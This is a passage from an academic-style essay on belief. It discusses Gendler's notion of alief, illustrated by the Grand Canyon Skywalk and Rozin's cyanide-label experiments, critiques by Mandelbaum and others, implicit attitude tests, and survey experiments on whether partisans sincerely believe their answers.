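Solomon (2026), in *Information about a human mind versus the world*, proposes that beliefs also differ in whether they provide information about a person's mind or about the world. In 2014, under the name Larisa Heiphetz, she published three experiments with Spelke and colleagues in which adults and children aged 8 to 10 heard factual, religious and opinion-based statements. Both age groups judged that factual statements revealed more about the world, opinions more about the speaker, and religious statements something about both. But the children, unlike the adults, thought religious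 statements revealed more about the world than about the believer. Heiphetz and colleagues suggest that adults may judge differently because they have more experience of diversity.

These experiments measured what listeners infer, so they do not show whether religious believers have a special attitude. When Ruth says that unemployment fell, Carl can guess which newspaper she reads, even though her belief is an ordinary one.

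## Alief: automatic responses that conflict with belief

The disagreement about George is over what is in his mind when he says that Trump is president. In cases of alief, the person's belief is clear, but she reacts as if she believed something else.

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A *New York Times* reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. Gendler (2008) reasons in *Alief and Belief* that nobody would step onto the walkway if they doubted it would hold. Visitors believe they are safe, but they also "alieve" something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

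Walking onto a wooden porch also sets off automatic responses, but people don't notice them because they fit the intention to walk. On the Skywalk, a visitor sees what she would see if she were stepping off a cliff. The sight makes her anxious and tenses her muscles to retreat, and she feels dizzy because what she sees doesn't match her sense of balance. These responses compete with her intention to keep walking, so she hesitates.

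### What an alief consists of

On the Skywalk, the three parts of the alief are the representation of a cliff, the feeling of fear and the impulse to step back. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts activates them together, whether or not she is aware of it. The impulse makes her more likely to step back, but she can resist it, as the visitors who reach the middle do. People also have aliefs that aren't currently active. For example, someone at home in bed has the Skywalk alief if a glass floor would frighten her.

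Gendler chose the name because alief is associative, automatic and arational. It is associative because experience, either the person's own or their ancestors', has linked its parts. It is automatic because the person does not decide to have it, and arational because it is not a response to reasons, good or bad. Gendler adds that aliefs usually involve feeling and lead to action, that other animals have them too, and that they develop before attitudes such as belief. In a companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) describes alief more simply, as roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

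Aliefs don't always involve fear. Gendler once flew to Baltimore without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. Similarly, someone who sets her watch five minutes fast may hurry when it shows 9:45, though she knows the time is 9:40.

The website LessWrong explains alief using the theory that people have a fast and a slow system of thought, with aliefs guiding fast reactions and beliefs informing slow reasoning. This is only an approximation because, as Nagel (2011) points out in *Gendler on alief*, people also form ordinary beliefs quickly and without effort, for example when they recognise a friend's face.

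### Rozin's experiments

Gendler relies heavily on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that well-educated Western adults often behave as if they believed in magic. They act as if brief contact could permanently transfer a property from one object to another, and as if what they did to an image could affect the thing it depicts. They hesitate to drink juice after someone has stirred a sterilised cockroach in it, or to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan. They throw darts much less accurately at pictures of people they like than at neutral faces.

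In one experiment, participants ate a square piece of good chocolate fudge. The experimenters then offered them two more pieces and made it clear that both came from the same source. One was shaped like a muffin and the other like realistic dog faeces. Participants were very reluctant to eat the piece that looked like faeces.

In another experiment, from 1986, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then put a label on each, choosing which bottle got "sugar" and which got "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide, even though they knew this was foolish.

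Participants chose which bottle got which label, so doubt about the contents cannot easily explain their reluctance. Someone who suspected the experimenter of tampering with the sugar would have had no more reason to avoid one bottle than the other.

In a 1990 follow-up by Rozin and two colleagues, one label read "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with "not" also written before a skull and crossbones. Participants again placed the labels themselves. The experimenter put half a spoonful of sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of red Kool-Aid. Participants were still quite reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though somewhat less so than in the original study.

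### Why Gendler thinks alief is a separate state

Gendler first rules out several familiar explanations. Rozin's participants were not trying to deceive anyone, nor were they deceiving themselves. A mother who deceives herself about her son's crime won't admit that he did it, but people on the Skywalk will say that the glass is safe. Forgetting does not explain the reactions either, since Gendler was talking about her missing wallet while she looked for it.

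Doubt is a more serious possibility, because even a tiny chance of falling 4,000 feet is frightening. The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but will walk under one if they are about to miss a train. He called this "half-belief", which people throw off when circumstances change. In her 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief*, Gendler replies that she could not throw off her reaction to a glass bridge. She would cross one to save her child, but she would still shudder. If she only had a train to catch, she might have to close her eyes. This is a good reply, because closing her eyes would not make the glass stronger, so it would help only if the sight of the drop was causing the fear.

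Gendler argues that alief is not belief because it does not respond to reality in the same way. People normally stop believing something when they learn it is false, but learning that a glass walkway is safe does not stop the fear of standing on it.

Imagination, like alief, does not have to match reality. But people can imagine almost anything they like, while nobody can simply decide to alieve that the Skywalk is an ordinary floor. There is also nothing wrong with imagining what one believes to be false. If someone's aliefs conflict with her beliefs, however, Gendler thinks something has gone wrong, because her impulses do not fit the world as she understands it.

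The "not poison" label invites people to imagine that the bottle does *not* contain cyanide, so if imagination were guiding them, they should have been happy to drink. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" activated the alief whatever the rest of the label said. An opponent could answer that nobody can read "not cyanide" without briefly imagining cyanide. But if that image affects people even though they reject what it represents, it works much as Gendler says an alief does.

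### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum asks whether the content of an alief is propositional or associative. Propositional content, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", can be true or false, and people can reason from it. Associative content is just one idea bringing another to mind, as salt brings pepper. Gendler leaves open whether the representation in an alief can be propositional, and Mandelbaum thinks her account has a problem either way.

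Mandelbaum cannot see how aliefs differ from beliefs if aliefs are propositional. The belief that there is a tiger in my bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and events inside or outside the body can bring them to mind. He cites early evidence that every concept carries a slight positive or negative feeling, which may be how people choose a coffee mug without comparing every mug. If that evidence is right, every belief comes with some feeling.

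Mandelbaum argues that if aliefs are merely associative, they cannot explain what Rozin's participants did. Someone who thinks "cyanide, dangerous, avoid" has no reason to avoid the bottle rather than the window. He contrasts the participants' response with an experiment in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, rather than friendlier towards the cup. Later and larger experiments did not find this effect, but a bad mood illustrates the same point, since it affects how a person treats everyone. Mandelbaum thinks people must have a thought about the bottle itself if they avoid it in particular.

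This argument is weaker than it looks, because perception can direct a response at an object. If a man has kicked a dog, the dog will avoid him and not the window behind him. Mandelbaum could say that the dog believes the man is dangerous, but he would need a further argument, because avoiding one particular thing doesn't show that the dog must have a belief.

Mandelbaum's other argument is that people seem to reason from their aliefs. People will pay a lot for clothes that a favourite celebrity has worn, but much less if someone has washed them since. Mandelbaum's example is a George Clooney fan, who seems to infer that washing removes some essence of Clooney. Few fans would say they believe in such an essence, so Mandelbaum concludes that the belief is unconscious.

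But washing does not always have this effect. Rozin's participants hesitated to wear a shirt that someone they disliked had worn, even after it was washed. If they had been reasoning from an unconscious belief about essences, washing should have made the shirt acceptable. The Clooney fan may also pay less for an ordinary reason, since she might consciously value a souvenir for its traces of the man who wore it.

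Mandelbaum also doubts that the bundle explains anything its parts do not. On the Skywalk, the feeling explains the fear and the impulse explains the step back, which seems to leave nothing for the alief as a whole to explain. Gendler had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that needing three words to describe an alief does not show that it is made of three simpler states. A baby may have a single response that combines perceiving its mother, feeling warmth and pursing its lips to drink, and only later develop separate beliefs and desires. Nagel adds that the parts may come in natural packages, but points out that on the Skywalk they seem to occur in sequence, with the sight of the drop causing the anxiety and the anxiety causing the hesitation. That sequence would explain the behaviour whether or not we call the whole an alief.

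Mandelbaum says he would accept alief as a new kind of state if someone found a case in which beliefs changed in response to evidence but aliefs with propositional content did not. He warns that this would be hard to establish, because people often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence.

### In between, or in conflict

Schwitzgebel would treat many such people as in-between cases of belief. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, he compares an attitude to a posture, which can match a typical posture more or less closely. One of his examples is Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a black student says something clever. Because she speaks but does not react like someone who believes in equality, Schwitzgebel thinks neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't believe it" is quite right. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics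 of Belief* argues more generally that when reasonable criteria conflict, we should choose between theories partly on practical grounds.

Gendler denies that her cases are in-between beliefs. She notes that Schwitzgebel introduced the idea for cases such as gradual forgetting, failing to think something through, and attitudes that vary with mood. Her reply works better for the Skywalk than for Juliet. The Skywalk visitor is frightened but not surprised when the glass holds, whereas Juliet is surprised by the student, which suggests that she expected something different.

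Others think that such people have two contradictory beliefs. Mandelbaum suspects that Rozin's participants unconsciously believed that one bottle contained cyanide. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, mention a related theory on which a person's beliefs are in separate fragments. This would fit the case of Ben, a driver in Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Ben knows that his usual bridge is closed for roadworks and will say so if asked, but he still sets off towards it in the morning. He might have an old belief that guides his driving and a newer one that guides what he says.

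The Skywalk is harder to explain this way. Someone who believed, even unconsciously, that the glass was about to give way should be relieved or puzzled when it didn't. Gendler says that a man who shrieks at slime in a horror film does not leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen.

Marley-Payne also questions whether responding to evidence separates what people say from how they automatically react. A student who reads a sound proof that some infinities are larger than others may need several attempts before he believes it. A baseball fielder who sees a ball in flight runs to the right place, even though he cannot say where it will land. So what people do without thinking can follow the evidence more closely than what they say. This is a good objection to using responsiveness to evidence as a general test for belief. But the contrast remains on the Skywalk,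 where reassurance from the staff affects what visitors say without stopping their trembling.

Glüer and Wikforss raise a different problem. We usually explain an action by what the person believed and wanted, so the more alief differs from belief, the less the resulting behaviour looks intentional. This fits trembling, but choosing the other cup of Kool-Aid does look intentional. Perhaps the participant felt uneasy about the "not poison" cup and chose the other one to avoid that feeling. An alief would then explain the unease, and an ordinary belief and desire would explain the choice.

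Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but not that it explains as much as Gendler says. Albahari suggests that different cases need different explanations. For example, a person with a phobia of heights may not have the same state of mind as someone who merely hesitates.

There is good reason to doubt Gendler's wider claim that alief influences much of everyday behaviour. Her 2007 draft supports it with experiments by the psychologist John Bargh. In one, people walked more slowly to the lift after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". Gendler wrote that hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. But when Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in 2012, using infrared sensors to time people, the words made no difference. The examples of the Skywalk and the bottles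 do not depend on this research.

### When automatic responses are more accurate

Nagel describes an experiment in which automatic responses may have been more accurate than beliefs, whereas Gendler's examples suggest the reverse. Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks for play money. Two decks gave large wins but lost money overall, and the other two gave small wins but made money. Players soon began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and they favoured the good ones before they could report any preference. Most could not explain the difference between the decks until about the 80th card. Other researchers replied that players knew more early on than Bechara's questions had revealed, but agreed that people could choose well without being able to say why.

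*The normativity of automaticity* (2012) similarly accepts the idea of alief but argues that Gendler exaggerates how insensitive aliefs are to norms.

Wanting to be consistent can also make stated attitudes less accurate. In a 1959 experiment, people spent an hour on tedious tasks with spools and pegs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those who got $1 later described the tasks more favourably, apparently because the money was too little to justify what they had said. Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack used a similar method in 2004 and found that a small payment changed people's stated attitudes but not their automatic ones.

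Nagel suggests that minor social rewards might have the same effect as the dollar. Someone who says things she doesn't mean in order to please her friends may gradually come to believe them. Williams and Funkhouser think social rewards produce sincere belief, and this would be one way for that to happen. Nagel leaves open how often it happens outside the laboratory.

### How alief differs from symbolic belief

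Alief differs from both factual and symbolic belief in several ways.

| | Response to evidence | Effect on action | Presence in what people say | Social audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual belief** ("the glass will hold") | Changes with good evidence | Guides action wherever it is relevant | People state it when the subject comes up | Not needed |
| **Symbolic belief** ("Trump is still president") | Often resists evidence | Disputed; may guide action only in some settings | People profess it, often prominently | Central |
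| **Alief** (fear on the glass) | Changes little with argument, more with repeated experience | Produces an immediate impulse that people can often resist | People may report the feeling but deny that it is accurate | Not needed |

An alief does not signal loyalty to a group. A visitor would tremble on the Skywalk even if she were alone, and in company she may well try to hide the trembling.

Groups can still influence which aliefs people have. A woman who grew up among people who revered the flag may flinch at the thought of stepping on it, even if she is no longer patriotic and nobody is watching. She flinches because of her upbringing, not to show loyalty.

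Alief does not explain George's claim either. A journalist who covered Trump's presidency might have called him "President Trump" out of habit in February 2021 and corrected herself at once, but George defended his claim when Klepper questioned it.

Alief affects what we can conclude from people's behaviour. Suppose a soldier says he is certain that he will go to paradise if he dies, and then freezes under fire. His fear does not show that he was insincere, just as trembling on a glass walkway does not show that a visitor doubts it will hold. His considered choices, such as whether he volunteers for a dangerous mission, are better evidence of what he believes.

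### What tests of automatic attitudes can show

Psychologists study automatic responses with "implicit" measures, inferring a person's attitude from how they perform a task. The Implicit Association Test, the best known of these, has a participant sort faces and words as fast as she can using two keys. If she is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do, researchers take this as a sign that she automatically prefers white people.

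Test scores agree only weakly with what people say. In 2005 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 126 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between scores and self-reports, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scores also predict behaviour weakly. In 2009 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. A correlation of that size accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues published a larger review of behaviour between social groups in 2019 and found that results varied so much that any single average would be misleading.

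It is also unclear whether the responses these tests measure cause the behaviour. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues examined 492 studies of attempts to change people's scores. Many procedures changed scores slightly, but the researchers found no evidence that this led to changes in behaviour.

None of this is much evidence of how often people's aliefs conflict with their beliefs, because a correlation compares different people and the conflict occurs within one person. If every visitor to the Skywalk were equally sure that the glass was safe, but some were terrified and others only a little nervous, the fear would conflict with the belief in all of them, but it would not correlate with the belief, because the belief would not vary.

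The tests also may not measure alief as Gendler describes it. How quickly someone matches a face to a word may indicate a link between two ideas, but an alief normally also includes a feeling and an impulse to act. A quick response could instead come from an ordinary belief. Kurdi and Banaji (2019) treat "implicit" and "explicit" mainly as a distinction between measures, and do not assume that the measures reflect different kinds of mental state.

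There is evidence that experience can change automatic responses without changing stated views. In 2006 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio showed white Americans a long stream of images and words that included many pairings of black people with positive material and white people with negative material. Participants did not notice the pattern. A control group was slower to recognise positive words after seeing black faces, but those who had seen the pairings showed no such bias, even two days later. Their answers to questions about race did not differ from the control group's. This fits Gendler's claim that aliefs depend on association, but it fits less well with her claim, quoted by Nagel, that aliefs cannot keep up with changes in the world.

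Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) question whether automatic responses are merely associative. They propose that "model-based" computation shapes automatic evaluations as well as deliberate ones. Such computation works out how good something is from an internal model of what leads to what, not just from past rewards. Suppose someone has always enjoyed a certain café and then learns that its new cook is terrible. If Melnikoff and Kurdi are right, her first reaction to the café's sign could change before she has had a bad meal there, whereas an alief that needed repeated experience to change would take longer.

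People also seem to know less about their implicit attitudes than about their fear of heights. A visitor clutching a guard's arm on the Skywalk knows she is afraid, although Gendler allows that some aliefs are unconscious. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* notes that people have accurately predicted their own implicit attitudes towards familiar targets such as racial groups, but might have inferred them from what they already knew. So Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris created new attitudes in 4,448 participants, and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. Participants' predictions were either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only when the two kinds happened to agree.

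## Do people mean what they tell surveys?

The partisan gap on a factual question is the difference between the average answers of two parties' supporters. If people give partisan answers to support their party, rewarding them for accuracy should shrink the gap. If they believe what they say, a reward should make no difference. American political scientists have been testing this since 2004, mostly with money as the reward.

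As Roy's case showed, a small payment can fail to expose an insincere answer. How many such answers it exposes depends on how sure people are of their beliefs. Suppose a survey pays $1 for correctly saying whether unemployment rose or fell under a president the respondents dislike, and each of them gets satisfaction worth 10 cents from saying it rose. Anna thinks there is a 65% chance that it fell and a 35% chance that it rose. Saying "fell" is worth 65 cents to her on average. Saying "rose" is worth 35 cents in expected winnings plus 10 cents of satisfaction, or 45 cents in total. The payment therefore changes her answer from "rose" to "fell".

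Beth also thinks unemployment probably fell, but she puts the chance that it fell at 52.5% and the chance that it rose at 47.5%. "Fell" is worth 52.5 cents to her and "rose" is worth 57.5 cents, so she keeps the partisan answer. A dollar changes someone's answer only if she thinks the other answer is more than 10 percentage points likelier to be right. The gap that remains after payment can therefore come from people like Beth as well as from people who really think unemployment rose.

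### The experiments of 2015

In 2015, two teams published the experiments that started this line of research. John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and placed each answer on a scale from the most Democratic to the most Republican. In one study, each correct answer earned an entry, worth roughly 17 cents on average, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. With this incentive, the gap between the parties fell from about 12% of the scale to 5%. In another study, which paid between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, the gap fell from about 15% to 6%.

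Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, reported surveys from 2004 and 2008 that asked nationally representative samples to estimate figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. George W. Bush was president, so Republicans who put unemployment too low and Democrats who put it too high made mistakes that flattered their own party. When correct answers earned nothing, 39.6% of partisans' answers were flattering mistakes and 28.1% were unflattering ones, a difference of 11.5 points. When a correct answer earned $1 or $2, the difference was 6.1 points.

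In 2008, some respondents got no money but read, in red letters, that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. The difference was 3.4 points with this appeal, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither. People who will give up a partisan answer because a researcher asks them to cannot have valued it much. Prior and colleagues think that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless something motivates them not to. But Bullock and colleagues found no clear effect from a brief appeal, and neither did the political scientist Adam Berinsky.

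Malka and Adelman object that these early studies asked mostly about matters the parties were not fighting over, so the gaps were small before anyone offered money. Bullock and colleagues also asked how unemployment had changed during Barack Obama's first term, which divided the parties much more. Payment reduced the gap on that question from 36.6% of the scale to 23.4%, a fall of about a third, compared with more than half in their main studies. In the 2008 survey, adding President Bush's name to the questions cut the effect of the incentives by about half, although a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

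### Forty-four studies together

In 2026 Matthew Graham published a reanalysis of this body of research. He collected the original data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, and scored them all the same way. In ordinary conditions the average partisan gap was about 19% of the scale. When researchers tried to discourage expressive answers, it fell by roughly a quarter, to about 14%.

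The result depends a good deal on what the researchers did.

| Technique | Why it should reveal expressive answers | Result in Graham's reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for correct answers | A partisan answer may lose the respondent money | Gap falls by about 6% of the scale, or a third of its size |
| Asking for honesty or accuracy | Respondents are reminded to set their feelings aside | Gap falls by about 2% of the scale |
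| Asking another question first | Respondents can express approval or dislike there instead | Gap falls by about 2% of the scale, but results vary widely |
| List experiments | Nobody can tell what an individual answered | No evidence of a fall |
| Checking against photographs or voting records | The researchers already know the truth | Strong evidence of expressive answers, from very few studies |

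The average effect of payment is smaller than the 2015 experiments suggested, and it comes from questions that researchers had chosen because they suspected partisan bias. Even on these, supporters of the two parties gave broadly similar answers. On questions where Democrats' average answer was closer to the Republican end of the scale, Republicans' average answer usually was too. The correlation between the two parties' averages was 0.81 in ordinary conditions and 0.86 with the treatments. Graham concludes that expressive responding is a modest part of partisan bias, which is itself a modest part of what people believe.

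The failure of list experiments to find anything might seem to show that people are sincere. In these experiments, one group of respondents sees, say, four statements, and another group sees the same four plus the one that interests the researchers. Each person reports only how many statements he agrees with. If the first group agrees with 1.2 on average and the second with 1.6, about 40% of people agree with the extra statement, but nobody has admitted to it individually.

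This should help if people give partisan answers because they worry about what someone will think of them. It helps much less with respondents who enjoy running down the other party, since they can still add one to their count. List experiments are also imprecise. When Berinsky asked Republicans directly whether Obama was a Muslim, 44% said yes, while his list experiment put the figure at 37%. Bullock and Lenz's review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, takes the gap to suggest that 7% of Republicans were insincere. In Graham's reanalysis, however, no single list experiment gives significant evidence of expressive responding.

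Graham found the strongest evidence of expressive answers on economic conditions, guns, immigration, presidents' popularity, recent news headlines and how people vote. The evidence was weakest on Covid, whom people would date and what sort of people belong to each party. Most of the studies covered only one topic, and very few used more than one technique, so people may seem honest about a topic because the researchers who studied it used a weak technique. The results therefore don't show that people are more honest about Covid than about guns.

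He also checked whether some kinds of people give more expressive answers than others. The treatments reduced the gap by 17% among people who only lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. One would expect the largest reduction among strong partisans, who should enjoy supporting their party more. The treatments also had a slightly larger effect on people who had not gone beyond high school. This too was unexpected, because a person has to know which answer helps her party before she can give it, and educated people should be better at this.

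Prior and colleagues, who measured political knowledge directly, had instead found that incentives greatly reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics and made no difference among people who knew little. A person can have a degree and ignore politics, so both results may be right. The treatments also had about three times as large an effect among white respondents as among Black respondents, which no theory had predicted.

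### Cheating and pleasing the researcher

Payment could shrink the gap without making answers more sincere. For example, someone who stands to win a dollar may look up the answer. Researchers set time limits to prevent this (Prior and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per question in 2004), but Graham thinks such precautions only partly work.

Comparing the two parties reduces the error caused by respondents looking up answers. Suppose Republicans' average answer is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, Democrats' is 40, and the correct answer is 0. If one in ten people in each party looks up the answer, the averages become 54 and 36. The gap falls only from 20 to 18 because both averages move in the same direction. Researchers who studied only Republicans would see a fall of 6 points and might attribute all of it to more honest answers. Cheating by one in ten respondents could not produce the one-third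 fall in the gap that Graham found when respondents were paid, though cheating by a third of them could.

Respondents might also give the answer they think the researcher wants, as Levy and Ross suggested to Hannon. If Republicans often gave liberal answers just to get the money, payment should narrow the partisan gap more when the correct answer favours Democrats. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* reports the opposite for the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, where payment reduced the gap by 7 points when the correct answer favoured Democrats and by 12 points when it favoured Republicans.

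This is reassuring about questions with an official answer, such as the unemployment rate, but less so about political rumours. Berinsky tested rumours with a different reward, letting some respondents finish the survey five minutes early if they accepted a rumour and others if they rejected it. Among Republicans who would save time by saying that Obama was not a Muslim, 42% said that he was, compared with 44% of those with no such incentive. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* estimates that the five minutes might have been worth about $3, which is more than most experiments pay. Most of the Republicans who said Obama was a Muslim therefore seem to have believed it, unless they valued the time less than that estimate implies.

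### Misreporting or congenial inference?

As Roy's case showed, payment can narrow the gap whether people were misreporting or had reached a partisan answer by congenial inference. Both theories predict that strong partisans and educated people will give more expressive answers. Graham did not find this pattern, which counts against both.

People who are trying to answer accurately can still differ by party. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* gives the example of people asked how inflation changed under Ronald Reagan. If all they remember is that Reagan was a Republican, Republicans may guess that inflation fell and Democrats that it rose, because each group relies on its general view of how well Republicans govern. Neither group is lying or trying to help its party, but paying them for correct answers might still change their responses by making them doubt this rule of thumb.

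Many respondents know that they are guessing. When Bullock and colleagues offered a "don't know" option without any reward, people chose it for 15% of their answers. When the researchers paid for correct answers and a smaller amount for "don't know", people chose it for 46%. The partisan gap disappeared when the researchers paid $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know".

That disappearance is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers scored each "don't know" at the middle of the scale, which automatically narrowed the gap. But the 46% still matters, because it means that many partisan answers come from people who have no settled view to misreport and would say so if the survey rewarded them for it.

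Some experiments try to determine whether payment makes people report their beliefs more honestly or think about the question differently. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood told respondents about the payment only after they had read the question. By then respondents may already have reached a partisan conclusion, so if the payment changes what they say, they were probably about to misreport. This method works only once per respondent, because they will expect a payment for the next question. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose which sources to consult before they answered. If payment made people more even-handed, they should have chosen less partisan sources, but it did not change their choices. This makes misreporting more plausible, although payment might still have led people to weigh the same sources more fairly.

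Another approach lets people express their feelings before the main question. Roy, for example, could first say what he thought of Biden. Graham and Omer Yair tried this in a study of how people tell facts from opinions. Partisans often classify an opinion they share as a fact, but they did so less when they could first say whether they agreed with it. This gave them no new reason to think harder, so the drop suggests that some of them already knew the difference. However, Graham's reanalysis found no consistent effect in most other studies of this type.

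An experiment published in 2023 by Steve Rathje and colleagues points the other way. They asked Americans to judge whether political headlines were true. Paying for correct judgements reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, they judged accuracy less well, even though nobody had paid them to get it wrong. A likely explanation is that thinking about what their allies wanted to hear affected their reasoning, which is closer to congenial inference than to lying.

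It is also unclear whether larger payments work better, as they should if people are weighing money against satisfaction. Bullock and colleagues saw larger reductions with larger payments, but Graham finds the evidence unconvincing in both of the experiments that varied the amount. Prior and colleagues found that a simple request worked about as well as payment, but Rathje and colleagues found that payment worked much better.

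### When researchers know the truth

The best evidence that people sometimes misreport their beliefs comes from unusual situations in which they must have known the right answer. In January 2017, Trump claimed that the crowd at his inauguration was larger than the one at Obama's. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabeled photographs of the two crowds and asked which had more people. The difference was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph with fewer people, compared with 2% of Clinton voters.

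Congenial inference can hardly explain this, because these Trump voters had the answer in front of them and nothing to remember or weigh. They had presumably recognised the pictures and wanted to take Trump's side. Robert Ross and Neil Levy published a replication in 2023, and in a reanalysis Graham treats the two studies together as strong evidence of expressive responding.

More than 15% of Trump voters might be willing to do this, since some may not have recognised the crowds. But about 85% gave an answer that did not help Trump. Most political questions also give people less occasion to say something they know is false, because few people know a fact like the unemployment rate as surely as they can see which of two crowds is bigger.

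Voting records allow a similar check. Republican politicians attacked voting by mail during the 2020 campaign, and Enrijeta Shino and colleagues then asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans who regularly voted by mail, according to state records, said they usually voted in person. Someone might forget how they voted once, so Graham counted only people who had used the same voting method in all four elections on record. It is hard to believe that so many of them had forgotten, or that forgetting would happen to match the party's new position.

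*Partisan Bias in Surveys* describes a slightly less clear case, studied by Schaffner and Cameron Roche. A month before the 2012 presidential election, the government announced a large fall in unemployment, and Republicans then became more likely to say that unemployment had risen. They were probably saying so to support their candidate, since the announcement was evidence that unemployment had fallen and gave them more reason to claim otherwise. But the good news might instead have reminded them of bad news that outweighed it.

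### The stolen election

The claim that fraud gave Joe Biden the presidency is a harder case because no photograph can refute it. In 2021, Graham and Yair used several techniques to test whether people who endorsed the claim believed it. They asked some people to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. They let others first say that electing Biden had been the wrong decision, in case that was what they wanted to express. Neither technique made Republicans noticeably less likely to endorse the claim. In a list experiment, an estimated 52.7% of Republicans agreed that Biden won only because of fraud, compared with 55.0% when asked directly.

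The researchers also asked people to bet on who would be president. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president the day after the inauguration. Each then chose one of two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one that could win only if Biden was. Only 20.9% chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted a Trump presidency switched to Biden when money was at stake.

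In July 2021 a rumour circulated that new evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. Of the Republicans who were simply asked, 14.9% predicted that this would happen, compared with 14.5% of those who made their prediction by choosing a ticket for a $500 draw.

The prizes make these bets look like a stronger test than they were. If each draw had one winner, a ticket for the correct outcome was worth about 10 cents on average, because thousands of people entered the second draw and about a thousand entered the first. A Republican who got 10 cents' worth of pleasure from backing Trump would have had almost no reason to choose the other ticket, even if he was certain that Trump would not return. People do not usually make this calculation, and the chance of $500 may have appealed to them. But the bets are convincing mainly because the other techniques gave the same result.

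People can also sincerely believe a claim without being sure of it. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the claim said that Biden's victory was "definitely" due to fraud, and the others said "probably". Graham and Yair asked the same people again later, scoring answers from 0 for "definitely would have won either way" to 1 for "definitely due to fraud". Those who had chosen "definitely due to fraud" averaged 0.91 the second time. Republicans who had been completely confident of Trump's earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when they answered again. Many people had evidently made up their minds about 2020 more firmly than about 2016.

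The samples came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for all Republicans. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that most people who say the election was stolen do so only to show support for their side. We can learn less from them about George, because someone can think Trump was cheated without thinking he is still flying on Air Force One.

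### The economy after Trump's return

Democrats and Republicans switched views of the economy after the 2024 election. In November, Democrats rated it much more highly than Republicans did, and by the following April the reverse was true. The economy could hardly have improved for one party and worsened for the other in five months, so this looks like a clear case of people cheering for their party.

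Graham tested this in April and May 2025, in an experiment described by Dolan (2025) in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. He asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. Some could earn $2 for a correct answer. Republicans' predictions were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer of payment and 0.38 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If payment had removed a third of the gap, as it does on average in Graham's reanalysis, the gap would have fallen to about 0.29.

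According to Dolan, the money did make people try harder, as they spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look for information. Graham also asked them to write down their thoughts before answering, and the reasoning of those who could win money was not noticeably more balanced. So there is little sign that people were lying or that a bit more effort would have brought the parties together.

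However, the experiment does not show that Republicans and Democrats perceived economic conditions differently, because a prediction depends on what someone expects the government to do. The day after the election, a Republican who thought Trump's policies would bring a boom could honestly raise his growth forecast, and a Democrat who thought they would cause a crash could honestly lower his, even if neither had noticed any change in prices or jobs.

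*Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which draws on daily Gallup polls, finds that party loyalty affects what people say about the national economy more than what they say about their personal finances. Congenial inference could explain this, since people know what is in their bank account and don't need to infer it from who is president. But cheerleading could also explain it, because the national economy reflects more on the president than one person's finances do.

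### Jokes and careless answers

People also give insincere answers that have nothing to do with their party. In 2026 Ross and colleagues reported that 10% of the 1,044 Australians they surveyed endorsed a conspiracy theory the researchers had made up about an army of raccoons. These respondents could not have learned it from a source they trusted, and endorsing it could not have shown loyalty to any group, because no group believed it. Presumably some were joking and others were not paying attention. A few may have thought it sounded possible, or assumed that a survey would have a reason to ask about it.

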